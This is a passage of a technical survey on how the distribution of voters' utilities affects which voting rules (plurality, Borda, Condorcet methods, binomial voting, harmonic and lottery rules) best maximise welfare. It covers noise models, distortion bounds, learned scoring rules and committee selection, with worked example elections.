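For plurality in the Plackett–Luce example, a is 1/2 and b is 1/3, so the formula guarantees 99% with 272 voters. That is more than the 157 in the table because the formula gives only an upper bound on the error.

The choice of k can greatly affect how often a sample of voters identifies the winner. In one of Garg and colleagues' real datasets, asking 400 voters for their single favourite identified the eventual winner only 80% of the time, while asking for their top two did so 99.9% of the time. They also studied ballots from participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget, and concluded that organisers have usually set k too low.

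Theoretical results on the number of voters often concern a harder task, which is to recover the complete order of the candidates. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, use the Mallows model, in which there is one true ranking and a ballot's probability falls by a constant factor φ for every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. With m candidates, they find:

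- Rules that follow pairwise majorities need a number of voters that grows only with the logarithm of m. No rule can do better than this.
- Borda needs at most a number that grows roughly as m² times a logarithm.
- Plurality needs a number that grows exponentially with m.

Plurality's poor result has little to do with finding the winner. Under this model, each candidate's share of first places is φ times that of the next stronger candidate. With ten candidates and φ = 1/2, the best two get 50% and 25% of first places, and about 60 voters are enough for a 99% chance of ordering them correctly. The worst two come first on about one ballot in 500 and one in 1,000, so ordering them as reliably takes about 16,600 voters. Caragiannis and colleagues cite work by Chierichetti and Kleinberg suggesting that plurality is not far from optimal when the aim is to find a single correct answer.

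Approving a fixed number k of candidates has the same weakness. *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* (Caragiannis and Micha, 2017) shows that recovering the full order takes exponentially many voters for any fixed k, but only polynomially many if k varies at random from voter to voter. Varying k helps because different values separate different pairs of candidates. According to Garg and colleagues, if only one pair matters, mixing values of k never beats using the best value for that pair.

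No rule needs the fewest voters under every kind of noise. Borda is the best possible rule for a model due to H. P. Young, which Pivato (2011) describes in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*. In this model, one candidate is truly the best, and a ballot becomes less likely by a constant factor for each place that this candidate drops. The order of the other candidates is random. The candidate with the highest Borda score is then the most likely to be the best, provided that all were equally likely beforehand.

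### A candidate who divides opinion

Now suppose voters' utilities are drawn independently from normal distributions, with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 for A, and mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1 for B and C. Voters tend to love or hate A, like the sushi customers ranking sea urchin, and have milder opinions of B and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| First places | 39.1% | 30.5% | 30.5% |
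| Second places | 14.3% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Last places | 46.6% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Expected Borda score per voter | 0.92 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

Plurality elects A, although A has the lowest average utility and comes last on almost half the ballots. Borda and antiplurality elect B or C. A wins under a positional rule if second place is worth less than about 0.30 of a first place, and loses if it is worth more.

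Adding voters doesn't help plurality. With 10,000 voters, A leads B by about 860 first-place votes, which is around ten standard deviations, so plurality makes the same mistake practically every time.

The swap proof fails here because A's noise no longer comes from the same distribution as B's. Using percentiles doesn't fix the proof, because A is more likely than B to have a utility above any number greater than 0.45, but also more likely to have one below any number less than 0.45. A's wide spread therefore gives it both more first places and more last places.

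Borda is right in this example, but unequal spreads can mislead it too. Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka (2015), in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, give an example with normal utilities for three candidates:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Expected Borda score per voter | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.40 |

A has the highest mean utility, and 55% of voters prefer A to B, while 64% prefer A to C. These majorities are small because voters' utilities for A vary so widely. B's majority over C is much larger, at 96%. Borda elects B, because B's large margin over C, the weakest candidate, raises its score more than A's two small margins raise A's. If C withdrew, Borda would elect A. Plurality elects A even with C in the race, because about 55% of voters rank A first.

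The two examples show that Borda is not always the right choice when a candidate is divisive. In the first, plurality elects a divisive candidate who is the worst, but in the second the divisive candidate is the best and Borda rejects it.

Rules based on pairwise majorities get both examples right, apart from the tie between B and C in the first. Procaccia and colleagues prove this more generally, in a model where voters form their opinions from noisy conversations with their neighbours in a social network. If all the noise is normal with equal spread, and no voter relies too heavily on one conversation, the majority rules and every rule that gives more points for each higher place recover the true order as the network grows. When spreads differ between candidates, only the majority rules keep this guarantee.

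The difference between two independent normal utilities is also normal, whatever their spreads, so its median equals its mean. More than half of voters therefore prefer the candidate with the higher mean utility. A wide spread can shrink this majority but can't reverse it.

### A candidate with a few passionate supporters

A majority can also choose the candidate with the lower average utility if the distributions have different shapes. Suppose utilities for A follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and minimum 1, so that their mean is 3, and every voter has a utility of exactly 2 for B. About 35% of voters (2^(−1.5)) have a utility above 2 for A. The other 65% vote for B, although A's average utility is 50% higher.

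With only two candidates, every positional rule elects B by a wide margin.

If A wins, A's supporters, who value A at 6 on average, gain 4 each, while B's supporters, who value A at about 1.36, lose about 0.64 each. Averaged over the whole electorate, the gain is 1.41 per voter and the loss is 0.41. The gain is very concentrated. Without the 5% of voters who value A most, all of whom have a utility above 7 for A, the two candidates would produce almost exactly the same total welfare.

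With a mean of 3 for A and a constant utility of 2 for B, the share of voters who prefer A depends on the shape of A's distribution:

| Utilities for A, all with mean 3 | Median | Prefer A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 6 | 3 | 67% |
| Exponential | 2.08 | 51% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 1.59 | 35% |

A majority prefers A to B if A's median utility is above B's constant utility of 2, while welfare depends on the mean. In a distribution with a long right tail, a few very large utilities raise the mean far above the median. B's utility lies between A's median and mean for the Pareto distribution, and just outside that range for the exponential.

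As in the 45-30-25 election with Pareto utilities, calling A the better candidate assumes that summed utility is the right standard.

### When the majority picks the best candidate

In *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, Pivato (2014) turns this comparison of means and medians into a general condition. For two candidates A and B, take each voter's utility for A minus their utility for B. If the mean of these differences is positive, A has higher welfare. If the median is positive, a majority prefers A. Pivato calls an electorate "reasonable" if the mean and the median have the same sign for every pair of candidates.

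In a reasonable electorate, the candidate with higher welfare wins each two-way majority vote. The candidate with the highest welfare therefore beats all the others and is the Condorcet winner. Majority cycles are impossible because the majority results follow the order of the candidates' welfare.

The condition always holds when the mean difference between two candidates is larger than the standard deviation of the differences. The median of any set of numbers is within one standard deviation of the mean, so the mean and median must then have the same sign. This test is stricter than necessary, because the condition also holds in the first example of a divisive candidate, where the mean difference between B and A is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 3.16.

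Pivato also proves that a large electorate is very likely to be reasonable if voters' utilities are independent draws from a distribution that meets the same condition and has a finite variance. In his example with seven candidates and 10,000 voters, the probability is at least 97.5%. This bound is cautious. For B against A in the divisive example, the same method gives a chance of error of up to about 1% with 10,000 voters, while a normal approximation gives less than one in a trillion.

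Several kinds of distribution meet the condition:

- **Normal utilities with different means.** The spreads can differ, and a voter's utilities for different candidates can be correlated.
- **Strength plus i.i.d. noise with a finite mean.** The difference between two noise draws is symmetric around zero even if the noise itself is lopsided, so Gumbel noise and therefore the usual utilities behind Plackett–Luce qualify.
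- **Independent exponential utilities with different means.** If the means are a and b, the share of voters who prefer the first candidate is a/(a + b), which is above one half exactly when a is larger.
- **Some spatial models.** Pivato proves it for voters whose ideal policies follow a normal distribution and whose utility falls with the square of their distance from a candidate. The candidate closest to the centre then wins every two-way vote and has the highest welfare.

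The Pareto candidate fails the condition against the constant one because the mean difference is 1 but the median difference is −0.41. Infinite variance doesn't cause this failure, although Pivato's theorem excludes candidates with infinite variance and the guarantee on the number of voters no longer applies.

The condition says nothing about positional rules. The example from Procaccia and colleagues satisfies it, because the utilities are normal, and Borda still elects the wrong candidate. Conversely, a Condorcet winner need not be the best candidate when the condition fails. Caragiannis and colleagues give a small election that illustrates both possibilities:

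| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Six of the eleven voters prefer A to B, and six prefer A to C, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B is ranked first on five ballots to A's four, and in the top two on nine to A's eight, so B wins under every positional rule. If the electorate is reasonable, A has the highest welfare. If each voter's utilities are instead three uniform draws sorted to match the ballot, B's expected welfare is 6.25 and A's is 5.75. We can't tell from these ballots alone which assumption is right.

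Pivato suggests asking a representative sample of voters how strongly they feel, for example through what they would be willing to pay, and checking whether means and medians agree. If they do, the whole electorate can hold a series of two-way votes. Voters who can predict each other's preferences still elect the Condorcet winner this way, even if they vote strategically. If means and medians disagree, another method is needed. The proposal relies on survey answers being honest and comparable between people, a difficulty that ranked ballots avoid.

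### Electorates made up of several groups

The results so far assume that all voters' utilities come from the same model. A mixture model better describes an electorate with two parties, or with urban and rural voters. It lets each candidate's strength vary between groups, so the groups can favour different candidates.

Suppose half the voters follow a Plackett–Luce model with weights 7, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, and the other half have weights 1, 5 and 4. Within the first group A is the strongest candidate and wins under every positional rule. Within the second group B does. The whole electorate votes as follows:

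| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Last places | 39.0% | 21.1% | 39.9% |
| Expected Borda score per voter | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.85 |

Plurality elects A, while Borda and antiplurality elect B. Adding voters only makes both results more certain, because the disagreement comes from the groups' preferences, not from chance. The top-k condition fails for the electorate as a whole because A is the most likely to be ranked first, but B is the most likely to be in a voter's top two.

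A majority of 53% prefers B to A, but which of the two has the higher average utility again depends on the tail of the utility distribution. If utilities are the logarithm of the weight plus Gumbel noise, which is light-tailed, B averages 1.15 and A 0.97, before adding the noise's mean. If utilities are Fréchet with tail index 1.5, which is heavy-tailed, every ballot stays the same but A's average is about 3% higher than B's. Borda, which elects B, therefore chooses the better candidate in the first case, and plurality, which elects A, does so in the second.

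Mixtures can also bring back majority cycles, even when no group has a cycle of its own. Suppose an electorate has three equally large groups, and the weights for A, B and C are 9, 3 and 1 in the first group, 1, 9 and 3 in the second, and 3, 1 and 9 in the third. Across the whole electorate, 53% prefer A to B, 53% prefer B to C, and 53% prefer C to A. The candidates' average utilities are equal, but slightly changing the weights would give one of them the highest average utility without breaking the cycle.

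When groups of voters differ only in how they order the same few favourites, every positional rule may still choose those favourites as the set of winners. Garg and colleagues give a mixture of Mallows models with this property, and they find that different rules often choose nearly the same small set of winners in real participatory budgeting data. They also construct a case in which two rules choose completely different pairs of winners.

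A mixture means something different if the candidates have a true quality and the groups make different mistakes. *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win*, by Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues, studied this with teams of computer programs voting on moves in the board game Go. In their model, each program forms a biased ranking of the moves, then adds random noise when it votes. Copies of one program share the same bias, so even a large team of them keeps choosing bad moves in a fixed share of positions. A large team of different programs with independent biases chooses the best move almost every time. The same reasoning suggests that a million voters who all rely on one misleading source can be less reliable than a much smaller number who make their mistakes independently.

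## Can a rule do well when the distribution is unknown?

The scores that maximise expected welfare depend on the distribution of utilities, which people choosing a voting rule rarely know. Researchers have tried guarding against the worst utilities that fit the ballots, looking for fixed scores that do reasonably well under many distributions, learning scores from a sample of utilities, and treating random errors in the ballots as evidence of how strongly voters feel.

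### The worst utilities that fit the ballots

For a given set of ballots, distortion is the largest ratio of the best candidate's welfare to the elected candidate's welfare over all utilities that fit the ballots. A rule's distortion is the largest such value over all possible sets of ballots.

Unless we restrict the utilities, every rule that doesn't use chance has infinite distortion. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) gives an example with 100 voters who split evenly between A and B. Suppose the rule elects A. If A's supporters value A at 1 and B at 0, while B's supporters value B at 100 and A at 0, B's welfare is 100 times A's. Increasing the value B's supporters place on B makes the ratio as large as we like.

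Choosing the winner by lottery helps only a little. Boutilier and colleagues point out that if every candidate comes first on at least one ballot, some candidate must have at most a 1/m chance of winning, and one voter may value that candidate enormously. The distortion is then at least m, no better than ignoring the ballots and picking a candidate at random.

Most studies therefore assume that each voter's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1, so every voter has the same total. This excludes electorates in which a few people care far more than everyone else. Flanigan and her co-authors doubt that real elections always satisfy the assumption, because a decision can affect a minority much more than the majority.

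Under this assumption, plurality's distortion is at most m². The winner has at least n/m first places, and a first choice is worth at least 1/m, so the winner's welfare is at least n/m². No candidate's welfare can exceed n. Working out the worst case exactly gives 1 + m²/2, which is 5.5 for three candidates and 51 for ten. With three candidates, the worst case is a three-way tie that A wins:

- One third of voters rank A first but value all three candidates equally.
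- One third value only B.
- One third rank C first and B second, value both at 1/2, and value A at 0.

According to Flanigan and colleagues, the distortion of any rule without a lottery must grow at least in proportion to m². Borda's distortion is infinite even when each voter's utilities add up to 1. Suppose half the voters rank the candidates A, B, C, D and the other half rank them D, B, C, A. Borda elects B, whose average score is 2, compared with 1.5 for A and D, even if every voter values only their first choice and so gets no utility from B.

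*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) proves that under the worst utilities, each voter always values their top few candidates equally and the rest at 0. Any other utilities are a weighted average of such patterns. For example, utilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are 20% of (1, 0, 0), 20% of (1/2, 1/2, 0) and 60% of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). An average can't give a worse ratio than the worst pattern in it, so with three candidates there are only three patterns to check for each ballot.

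This makes it easy to find the distortion in the 45-30-25 election:

| Elected | Elected candidate's welfare in the worst case | Best rival's welfare | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 57.5 (B) | 3.8 |
| B | 10 | 55 (A) | 5.5 |
| C | 8.3 | 60.8 (B) | 7.3 |

A is the safest choice, although 55 voters rank it last. A voter's first choice must be worth at least 1/3, but a lower choice may be worth nothing, so only first places guarantee any welfare. The worst-case standard therefore selects A, as do the best scores for heavy-tailed utilities, but for a different reason.

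### Choosing by lottery

A lottery can protect against several bad cases at once. For the same 100 ballots, the linear program of Ebadian and colleagues gives A a 37% chance of winning, B 38% and C 25%. The distortion, now calculated from the winner's expected welfare, falls to 1.8. The drawback is that C, whom only 25 voters rank first, wins a quarter of the time. Flanigan and colleagues left lotteries out of their study because of the political obstacles to using them.

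Even the best lottery has high distortion when there are many candidates. With 100 candidates and ten equal groups of voters, each with a different favourite, some group's favourite has at most a 10% chance of winning. If that group values only its favourite and everyone else values all 100 candidates equally, the distortion is at least 5.7. Boutilier and colleagues use this construction to show that the lowest possible distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of candidates.

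They also proposed the harmonic rule, which gives a candidate 1/k points for being in place k on a ballot. A coin toss then decides between picking a candidate at random and picking one with probability proportional to points. The score is 1/k because a candidate in place k can't be worth more than that to the voter, given that the k − 1 candidates above are worth at least as much. A candidate's total points are therefore at least as high as their welfare.

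The rest of the proof considers two cases, with L = ln m + 1. The points on one ballot add up to at most L.

1. If the best candidate has at least n√(L/m) points, the proportional lottery elects them with probability at least 1/√(mL).
2. If they have fewer points, their welfare is also below n√(L/m). A random candidate has an expected welfare of n/m, which is more than 1/√(mL) of that.

The coin toss halves both figures, so the distortion is at most 2√(mL), which is 11.5 for ten candidates. Picking one of the ten at random guarantees a distortion of at most 10, and the harmonic rule's guarantee is better only with 15 or more candidates. Ebadian and colleagues likewise find that, for a few candidates, exact bounds are much lower than the bounds given by the general formulas and lead to different recommendations.

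*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) confirms that the harmonic rule's distortion grows like √(m log m) when each voter's utilities add up to 1. If utilities instead run from 0 for the last choice to 1 for the first, it grows faster, at slightly more than m^(2/3), so the result depends on how we put voters' utilities on a common scale. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) reports that a newer method, the Stable Lottery Rule, achieves the best possible growth, √m, when utilities add up to 1.

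### Expected distortion

Worst-case distortion assumes the most damaging utilities, however unlikely they are. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* keeps the worst case for the ballots but averages over the utilities. For a fixed set of ballots, each voter draws m utilities from a common distribution and assigns them, highest first, to the m candidates in the order of their ballot. Expected distortion is the average ratio of the elected candidate's welfare to the best candidate's.

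This ratio divides the elected candidate's welfare by the best candidate's, the reverse of the ratio used in worst-case distortion, so it lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. With the best candidate's welfare in the numerator, the average can be infinite even for utilities between 0 and 1, because the elected candidate's welfare is sometimes almost zero.

With two candidates, the distribution doesn't matter. Majority voting maximises both expected welfare and expected distortion for any common distribution of non-negative utilities. For welfare, this is because a first choice is worth at least as much on average as a second choice, so more first places mean more expected welfare. For expected distortion, imagine that one voter switches from B to A. The voter's larger draw now goes to A and the smaller one to B. This can't lower A's welfare as a share of the best candidate's, so A's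 expected distortion rises with the number of A voters. (The majority chose the worse candidate in some earlier examples because A's and B's utilities came from different distributions.)

With more candidates, the two goals can conflict badly. Suppose a tiny chance of a gigantic utility makes one first place worth more on average than second places from all the voters combined. Maximising expected welfare then requires electing the candidate with the most first places. But in almost every election no voter has a gigantic utility, and a candidate whom everyone ranks second may be far better. The paper constructs cases in which maximising expected welfare does almost as badly on expected distortion as choosing a candidate at random.

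These cases arise only when the distribution changes with the number of voters and candidates. For any fixed distribution on [0, 1] with a positive mean, the rule that maximises expected welfare comes arbitrarily close to the best expected distortion as the number of voters grows.

### Binomial voting

The same paper proposes a scoring rule that doesn't require knowledge of the distribution. Binomial voting gives place k a score of

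C(m, k) + C(m, k + 1) + … + C(m, m).

With four candidates, the scores are 4 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 15 for first place, 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 for second, 4 + 1 = 5 for third and 1 for last.

| Candidates | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 | | |
| 4 | 15 | 11 | 5 | 1 | |
| 5 | 31 | 26 | 16 | 6 | 1 |

Dividing a score by 2^m gives the chance that the k-th highest of m draws exceeds the median of their distribution, since each draw is above the median with probability one half. With four candidates, these chances are 94%, 69%, 31% and 6%, from the highest draw to the lowest.

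With three candidates, the binomial scores are equally spaced, so binomial voting is the same as Borda. For any number of candidates, the binomial scores are equivalent to the best scores for polarised voters, who are equally likely to love or hate each candidate. In *Beyond the worst case*, Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) likewise describe binomial voting as essentially the best rule for utilities decided by a fair coin toss.

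If all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and their median is ν, binomial voting achieves at least ν/2 of the highest expected welfare that any rule can achieve. The proof has three steps:

1. A k-th choice exceeds the median with a probability of at least s_k/2^m, where s_k is the score for place k. Its average utility is therefore at least ν × s_k/2^m.
2. The scores on one ballot average 2^m/2 per candidate. The winner has at least the average total, so the winner's expected welfare is at least nν/2.
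3. No candidate's welfare can exceed n.

For symmetric utilities on [0, 1], the guarantee is 25%. It is much weaker for strongly skewed utilities, whose median is close to the minimum. If utilities are exponential with mean 0.1, cut off at 1, the median is 0.07 and the guarantee is 3.5%. If each utility is 1 with probability 10% and otherwise 0, the median is 0 and there is no guarantee.

However, picking a candidate at random satisfies the same guarantee. A random candidate's expected welfare is n times the mean utility, and the mean is at least ν/2 because at least half of all draws are at or above the median. For symmetric utilities on [0, 1], picking at random even guarantees one half. The theorem therefore doesn't show that binomial voting makes good use of the ballots.

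Effectiveness, which measures a rule's gain over a random winner, is more informative here. The figures below are new calculations that assume ten candidates, i.i.d. utilities and a large electorate. "Harmonic" is the rule that elects the candidate with the most harmonic points, without a lottery.

| Utilities | Binomial | Borda | Harmonic | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin toss, 0 or 1 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 61.8% | 84.8% |
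| Uniform | 92.8% | 95.3% | 77.1% | 95.3% |
| Normal | 88.5% | 93.2% | 78.4% | 93.8% |
| Exponential | 77.7% | 82.6% | 85.6% | 88.6% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 52.2% | 57.2% | 67.4% | 67.5% |

Binomial voting uses the ballots well, but Borda beats it in every row except the coin toss. The harmonic scores are almost perfect for this Pareto distribution, although Boutilier and colleagues derived them without assuming a distribution. Of the three fixed rules, Borda is the safest choice for someone who considers all five distributions possible, because it achieves at least 84% of what the best scores would under each of them. Binomial voting falls to 77% under the Pareto, and the harmonic scores fall to 73% under the coin toss.

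### Why no fixed rule always works

No rule can come close to the best expected welfare for every distribution on [0, 1]. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* proves this with utilities that are either 0 or 1. For example, an election could have 1,000 candidates, with A in 100th place on every ballot and the others spread evenly over the remaining places. If each utility is 1 with probability 13%, a typical voter has utility 1 for about 130 candidates. Almost every voter then has utility 1 for A, while the average rival gives only 0.13 per voter. If the probability is 7%, a typical voter has utility 1 for only about 70 candidates, so A gives almost nothing, far less than the average rival. The ballots are the same in both cases, so whichever candidate a rule elects is a bad choice in one of them.

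Partial knowledge of the distribution helps. Binomial voting can use another quantile instead of the median. The score for place k is then the chance that at least k of m draws exceed that quantile. If a fraction p of utilities lie below a value Q, the guarantee becomes (1 − p) × Q. For utilities that are 1 with probability 10%, choosing p = 0.9 raises the guarantee from zero to 10%. With four candidates, a second place is then worth about 15% of a first place, so the rule is close to plurality. As the number of known quantiles grows, the scores from a generalised version of the rule approach the best scores for the distribution.

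Knowing the exact distribution isn't always enough, because strong preferences may be too rare to detect from ballots. Caragiannis and Fehrs consider a large electorate in which, on average, only one utility across all voters and candidates is 1 and the rest are 0. There is a 63% chance that at least one voter values some candidate at 1, but voters who value every candidate at 0 still rank the candidates, at random. No rule can make the winner's expected welfare more than 4/m, where m is the number of candidates, so when m is large, choosing a winner at random is close to the best that any rule can do with the ballots.

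Asking each voter one question is enough to fix this example. If voters say whether their first choice is worth 1, the organisers can count only the first places from voters who say yes. The winner then has at least half the best candidate's expected welfare, however many candidates stand. Caragiannis and Fehrs extend the method to any probability p that a utility is 1 by asking about the candidate in place pm (rounded down, but at least first place). They prove that the best candidate's expected welfare is then at most 27 times the winner's. The organisers must know p to choose the right question.

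### Learning scores from a sample

When the distribution is unknown, Boutilier and colleagues use a sample of past or simulated elections with both ballots and utilities available. They choose the scores whose winners would have had the highest average welfare across these elections. The method allows candidates to differ in strength and voters to influence each other, but the sampled elections must be independent and come from the same distribution as future ones.

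The required number of elections depends on how flexible the rule is. Let ε be the acceptable loss in expected welfare compared with the best rule of the same type, and δ the acceptable chance of losing more than ε.

- If voters approve their top k candidates and only k has to be chosen, the required number grows in proportion to log(m/δ)/ε².
- If every place can have its own score, (m·log m + log(1/δ))/ε² elections are enough, up to a constant factor, and at least (m + log(1/δ))/ε² are necessary.

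Halving the acceptable loss therefore requires about four times as many elections. The number of voters in each election doesn't appear in either bound. The guarantee covers only rules of the chosen type, so a search among scoring rules will miss the best rule if it isn't one of them, even with more data.

Finding the best scores for a sample is also computationally hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in every case. Boutilier and colleagues wrote the problem as a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the joke ratings described earlier, a workstation took 23.6 hours to find scores within about 1.5% of the optimum.

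The learned scores, Borda and the harmonic scores all had average losses below 0.9% on 406 new groups of raters. When each rater approved their top three jokes, the average loss was 1.13%, and the loss in the worst group was about 15%. Borda's average loss was also below 1% in simulations with uniform utilities. Choosing the winner at random would give a loss of about 8% with ten candidates and 100 voters, so Borda achieves nearly all of the possible gain over a random choice.

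The joke experiment gives little reason to prefer learned scores to Borda. However, 100 training elections is far fewer than the theory requires, and the ratings may not have differed enough from a normal distribution for learning to help. Learning should matter more when utilities are heavily skewed. The main difficulty is getting the utilities, because voters may find them hard to state and they must be comparable between people.

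### When noise reveals strength of feeling

Ballots can contain information about strength of preference if voters make mistakes. Suppose 51% of voters value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while 49% value B at 1 and A at 0. If everyone votes accurately, A wins and the distortion is 96. Now suppose voters follow the Plackett–Luce model with weights exp(βu), where u is the true utility and a larger β means less noise. With β = 3, the first group votes almost at random, while 95% of the second group vote for B, so B wins with 72% of the vote.

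*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that many noisy comparisons from a single voter would reveal that voter's utilities, apart from an unknown constant. One noisy ballot from each of many voters is also useful, though less obviously so. The paper proves that with such ballots, Borda's distortion grows no faster than β² in a large electorate, whatever the number of candidates.

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* improves this bound. If true utilities lie between 0 and 1, the distortion of Borda is at most

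β × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

This is 2.2 for β = 1, 3.3 for β = 3 and 5.1 for β = 5. The same bound applies to Copeland's rule, which elects the candidate who wins the most two-way contests. The bound is nearly tight for both rules when β is large. The 2025 paper had also shown that maximal lotteries, a lottery-based rule, has half this distortion. No rule can do better if it gives a candidate who loses every two-way contest less than a 1/m chance of winning.

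Noise also explains why Borda no longer has infinite distortion. In the example where Borda elected B, every voter ranked B second but got no utility from B. Noisy voters who value only their first choice would order the other three candidates at random, so B would lose the advantage of always being second.

Plurality does much worse in this model because similar candidates split the vote. Suppose there are 100 candidates and β = 5. Suppose also that 2% of voters value only candidate A, while the other 98% value A at 0 and the remaining 99 candidates equally. A gets about 1.2% of first places and each of the others gets about 1.0%, so A wins with a distortion of 49. In general, plurality's distortion grows at least in proportion to the smaller of e^β and m.

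Plurality veto, in which voters take turns removing first-place votes from their least favourite remaining candidates, has a distortion of at least β·ln(m)/6 under certain conditions. This lower bound also grows with the number of candidates, m, but it exceeds Borda's upper bound only when m is more than about 400.

These papers connect their results to the training of language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and researchers usually describe the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Plackett–Luce model for two options. This training already uses methods similar to Borda, and the 2026 bound gives them a welfare guarantee even when people have different preferences.

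The bounds hold for any distribution of true utilities between 0 and 1, but they rely on a known link between utilities and ballots. As shown earlier, the same Plackett–Luce ballots can fit both light-tailed and heavy-tailed utilities, and the best candidate differs between the two. These papers exclude the heavy-tailed case by assuming that a voter's true utility for a candidate is proportional to the logarithm of that candidate's weight.

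They also assume that β is the same for everyone. Suppose half the voters value A at 1 and B at 0 but are unsure, with β = 1. The other half value B at 0.5 and A at 0 and are more confident, with β = 5. About 73% of the first group vote for A and 92% of the second vote for B. B wins with 60% of the vote, although A's welfare is twice as high, because the ballots reflect the second group's confidence as well as its strength of preference.

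## How does the distribution of utility change the best committee?

When an election fills several seats, the best committee depends on the distribution of utilities and on how a voter's utility for a committee depends on its members.

### Two ways to value a committee

The simplest assumption is that a voter's utility for a committee is the sum of their utilities for its members. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris, 2026) gives the example of a committee of projects, where a voter may benefit from every project selected. If the committee consists of representatives, a voter may care mainly about the one they value most. We call these the sum aim and the best-member aim, and they are the same when there is only one seat.

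*Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* (Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) adopts the best-member aim, partly because the sum can produce a "tyranny of the majority". Suppose five people choose five options together, and three of them share tastes. Those three may get all five of their favourites under the sum aim, whereas the best set under the best-member aim includes everyone's first choice.

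*What Do We Elect Committees For?* (Skowron 2016) relates the choice of aim to how the committee makes decisions. In one version of the model, each voter cares about a single issue and approves the candidates who share their view on it. If a randomly chosen member decides each issue, a voter's chance of getting their way is the share of members they approve, so the sum aim is appropriate. If decisions must be unanimous, one like-minded member can block a proposal the voter opposes, so for bodies such as juries Skowron recommends rules that focus on representation. Majority voting falls between the two, because a voter needs to agree with at least half of the members. In an example with six voters and three seats, the same committee satisfies five voters if it decides by majority, but only four on average if a random member decides.

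### The best rule for each aim

Let e_j again be the average utility of a voter's j-th choice, and suppose that utilities are i.i.d. Apesteguia and colleagues proved that with one seat, the best rule gives e_j points to each voter's j-th choice. The same reasoning works for committees.

Under the sum aim, a voter's expected utility for a committee is the sum of e_j over the places its members hold on the voter's ballot. Adding this up over all voters gives the sum of the members' individual scores, so the best committee is the k candidates with the highest scores. For uniform utilities, this rule is k-Borda.

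Under the best-member aim, a voter's utility for a committee is their utility for the member they rank highest. If that member is in place j on the ballot, the voter's expected utility for the committee is e_j, the expected utility of a candidate in that place. The expected value of a maximum usually differs from the maximum of the expected values, but here the two are equal because the ballot shows which member the voter values most. The best committee is therefore the one with the highest sum of these scores over all voters. This is the Chamberlin–Courant rule with the scores e_j in place of Borda scores, and for uniform utilities it is the ordinary rule.

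No rule that uses only rankings can beat these two on average. We can still rescale the scores to run from 1 to 0, since every committee has the same number of members.

The framework of Latifian and colleagues also covers aims in between, such as counting a voter's favourite member in full and their second favourite at half weight. The averages e_j are enough to find the best rule for any such weights, but not if a voter's utility for a committee is, say, the square root of the sum of squares of their utilities for its members. The expected square root also depends on how a voter's utilities vary around their averages, so the best rule needs a separate score for every combination of places.

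### An election with two seats

Suppose 100 voters elect two of four candidates:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B | D |
| 35 | B | C | A | D |
| 25 | D | C | A | B |

C is everyone's second choice and nobody's first. The best scores for each place are:

| Utilities | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Exponential | 1 | 5/11 | 2/11 | 0 |
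| Pareto, α = 2 | 1 | 3/11 | 1/11 | 0 |

Under the sum aim, the two candidates with the highest totals win:

| Utilities | A | B | C | D | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 60.0 | 48.3 | 66.7 | 25.0 | A and C |
| Exponential | 50.9 | 42.3 | 45.5 | 25.0 | A and C |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 45.5 | 38.6 | 27.3 | 25.0 | A and B |

C has the highest score under the uniform distribution but drops to third under the Pareto distribution. C loses the seat even when the tail is not very heavy, since B overtakes C once α is below about 7.6.

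Under the best-member aim, we have to score whole committees:

| Utilities | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, D | B, D | C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 83.3 | 80.0 | 78.3 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 75.0 |
| Exponential | 79.5 | 67.3 | 64.5 | 71.4 | 67.3 | 59.1 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 77.3 | 56.4 | 52.7 | 68.2 | 63.6 | 45.5 |

A and B win in all three cases because replacing C with B in a committee of A and C adds more utility than it removes. The 40 voters who rank A first are unaffected, since they already have their favourite. The 35 who rank B first move from their second choice to their first, while the 25 who rank D first move from their second to their third. With uniform utilities, each move is worth a third of a point, so the gain is 11.7 points and the loss is 8.3. With heavier tails, the step from second to first place is worth more than the step from third to second, so the advantage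 of A and B grows.

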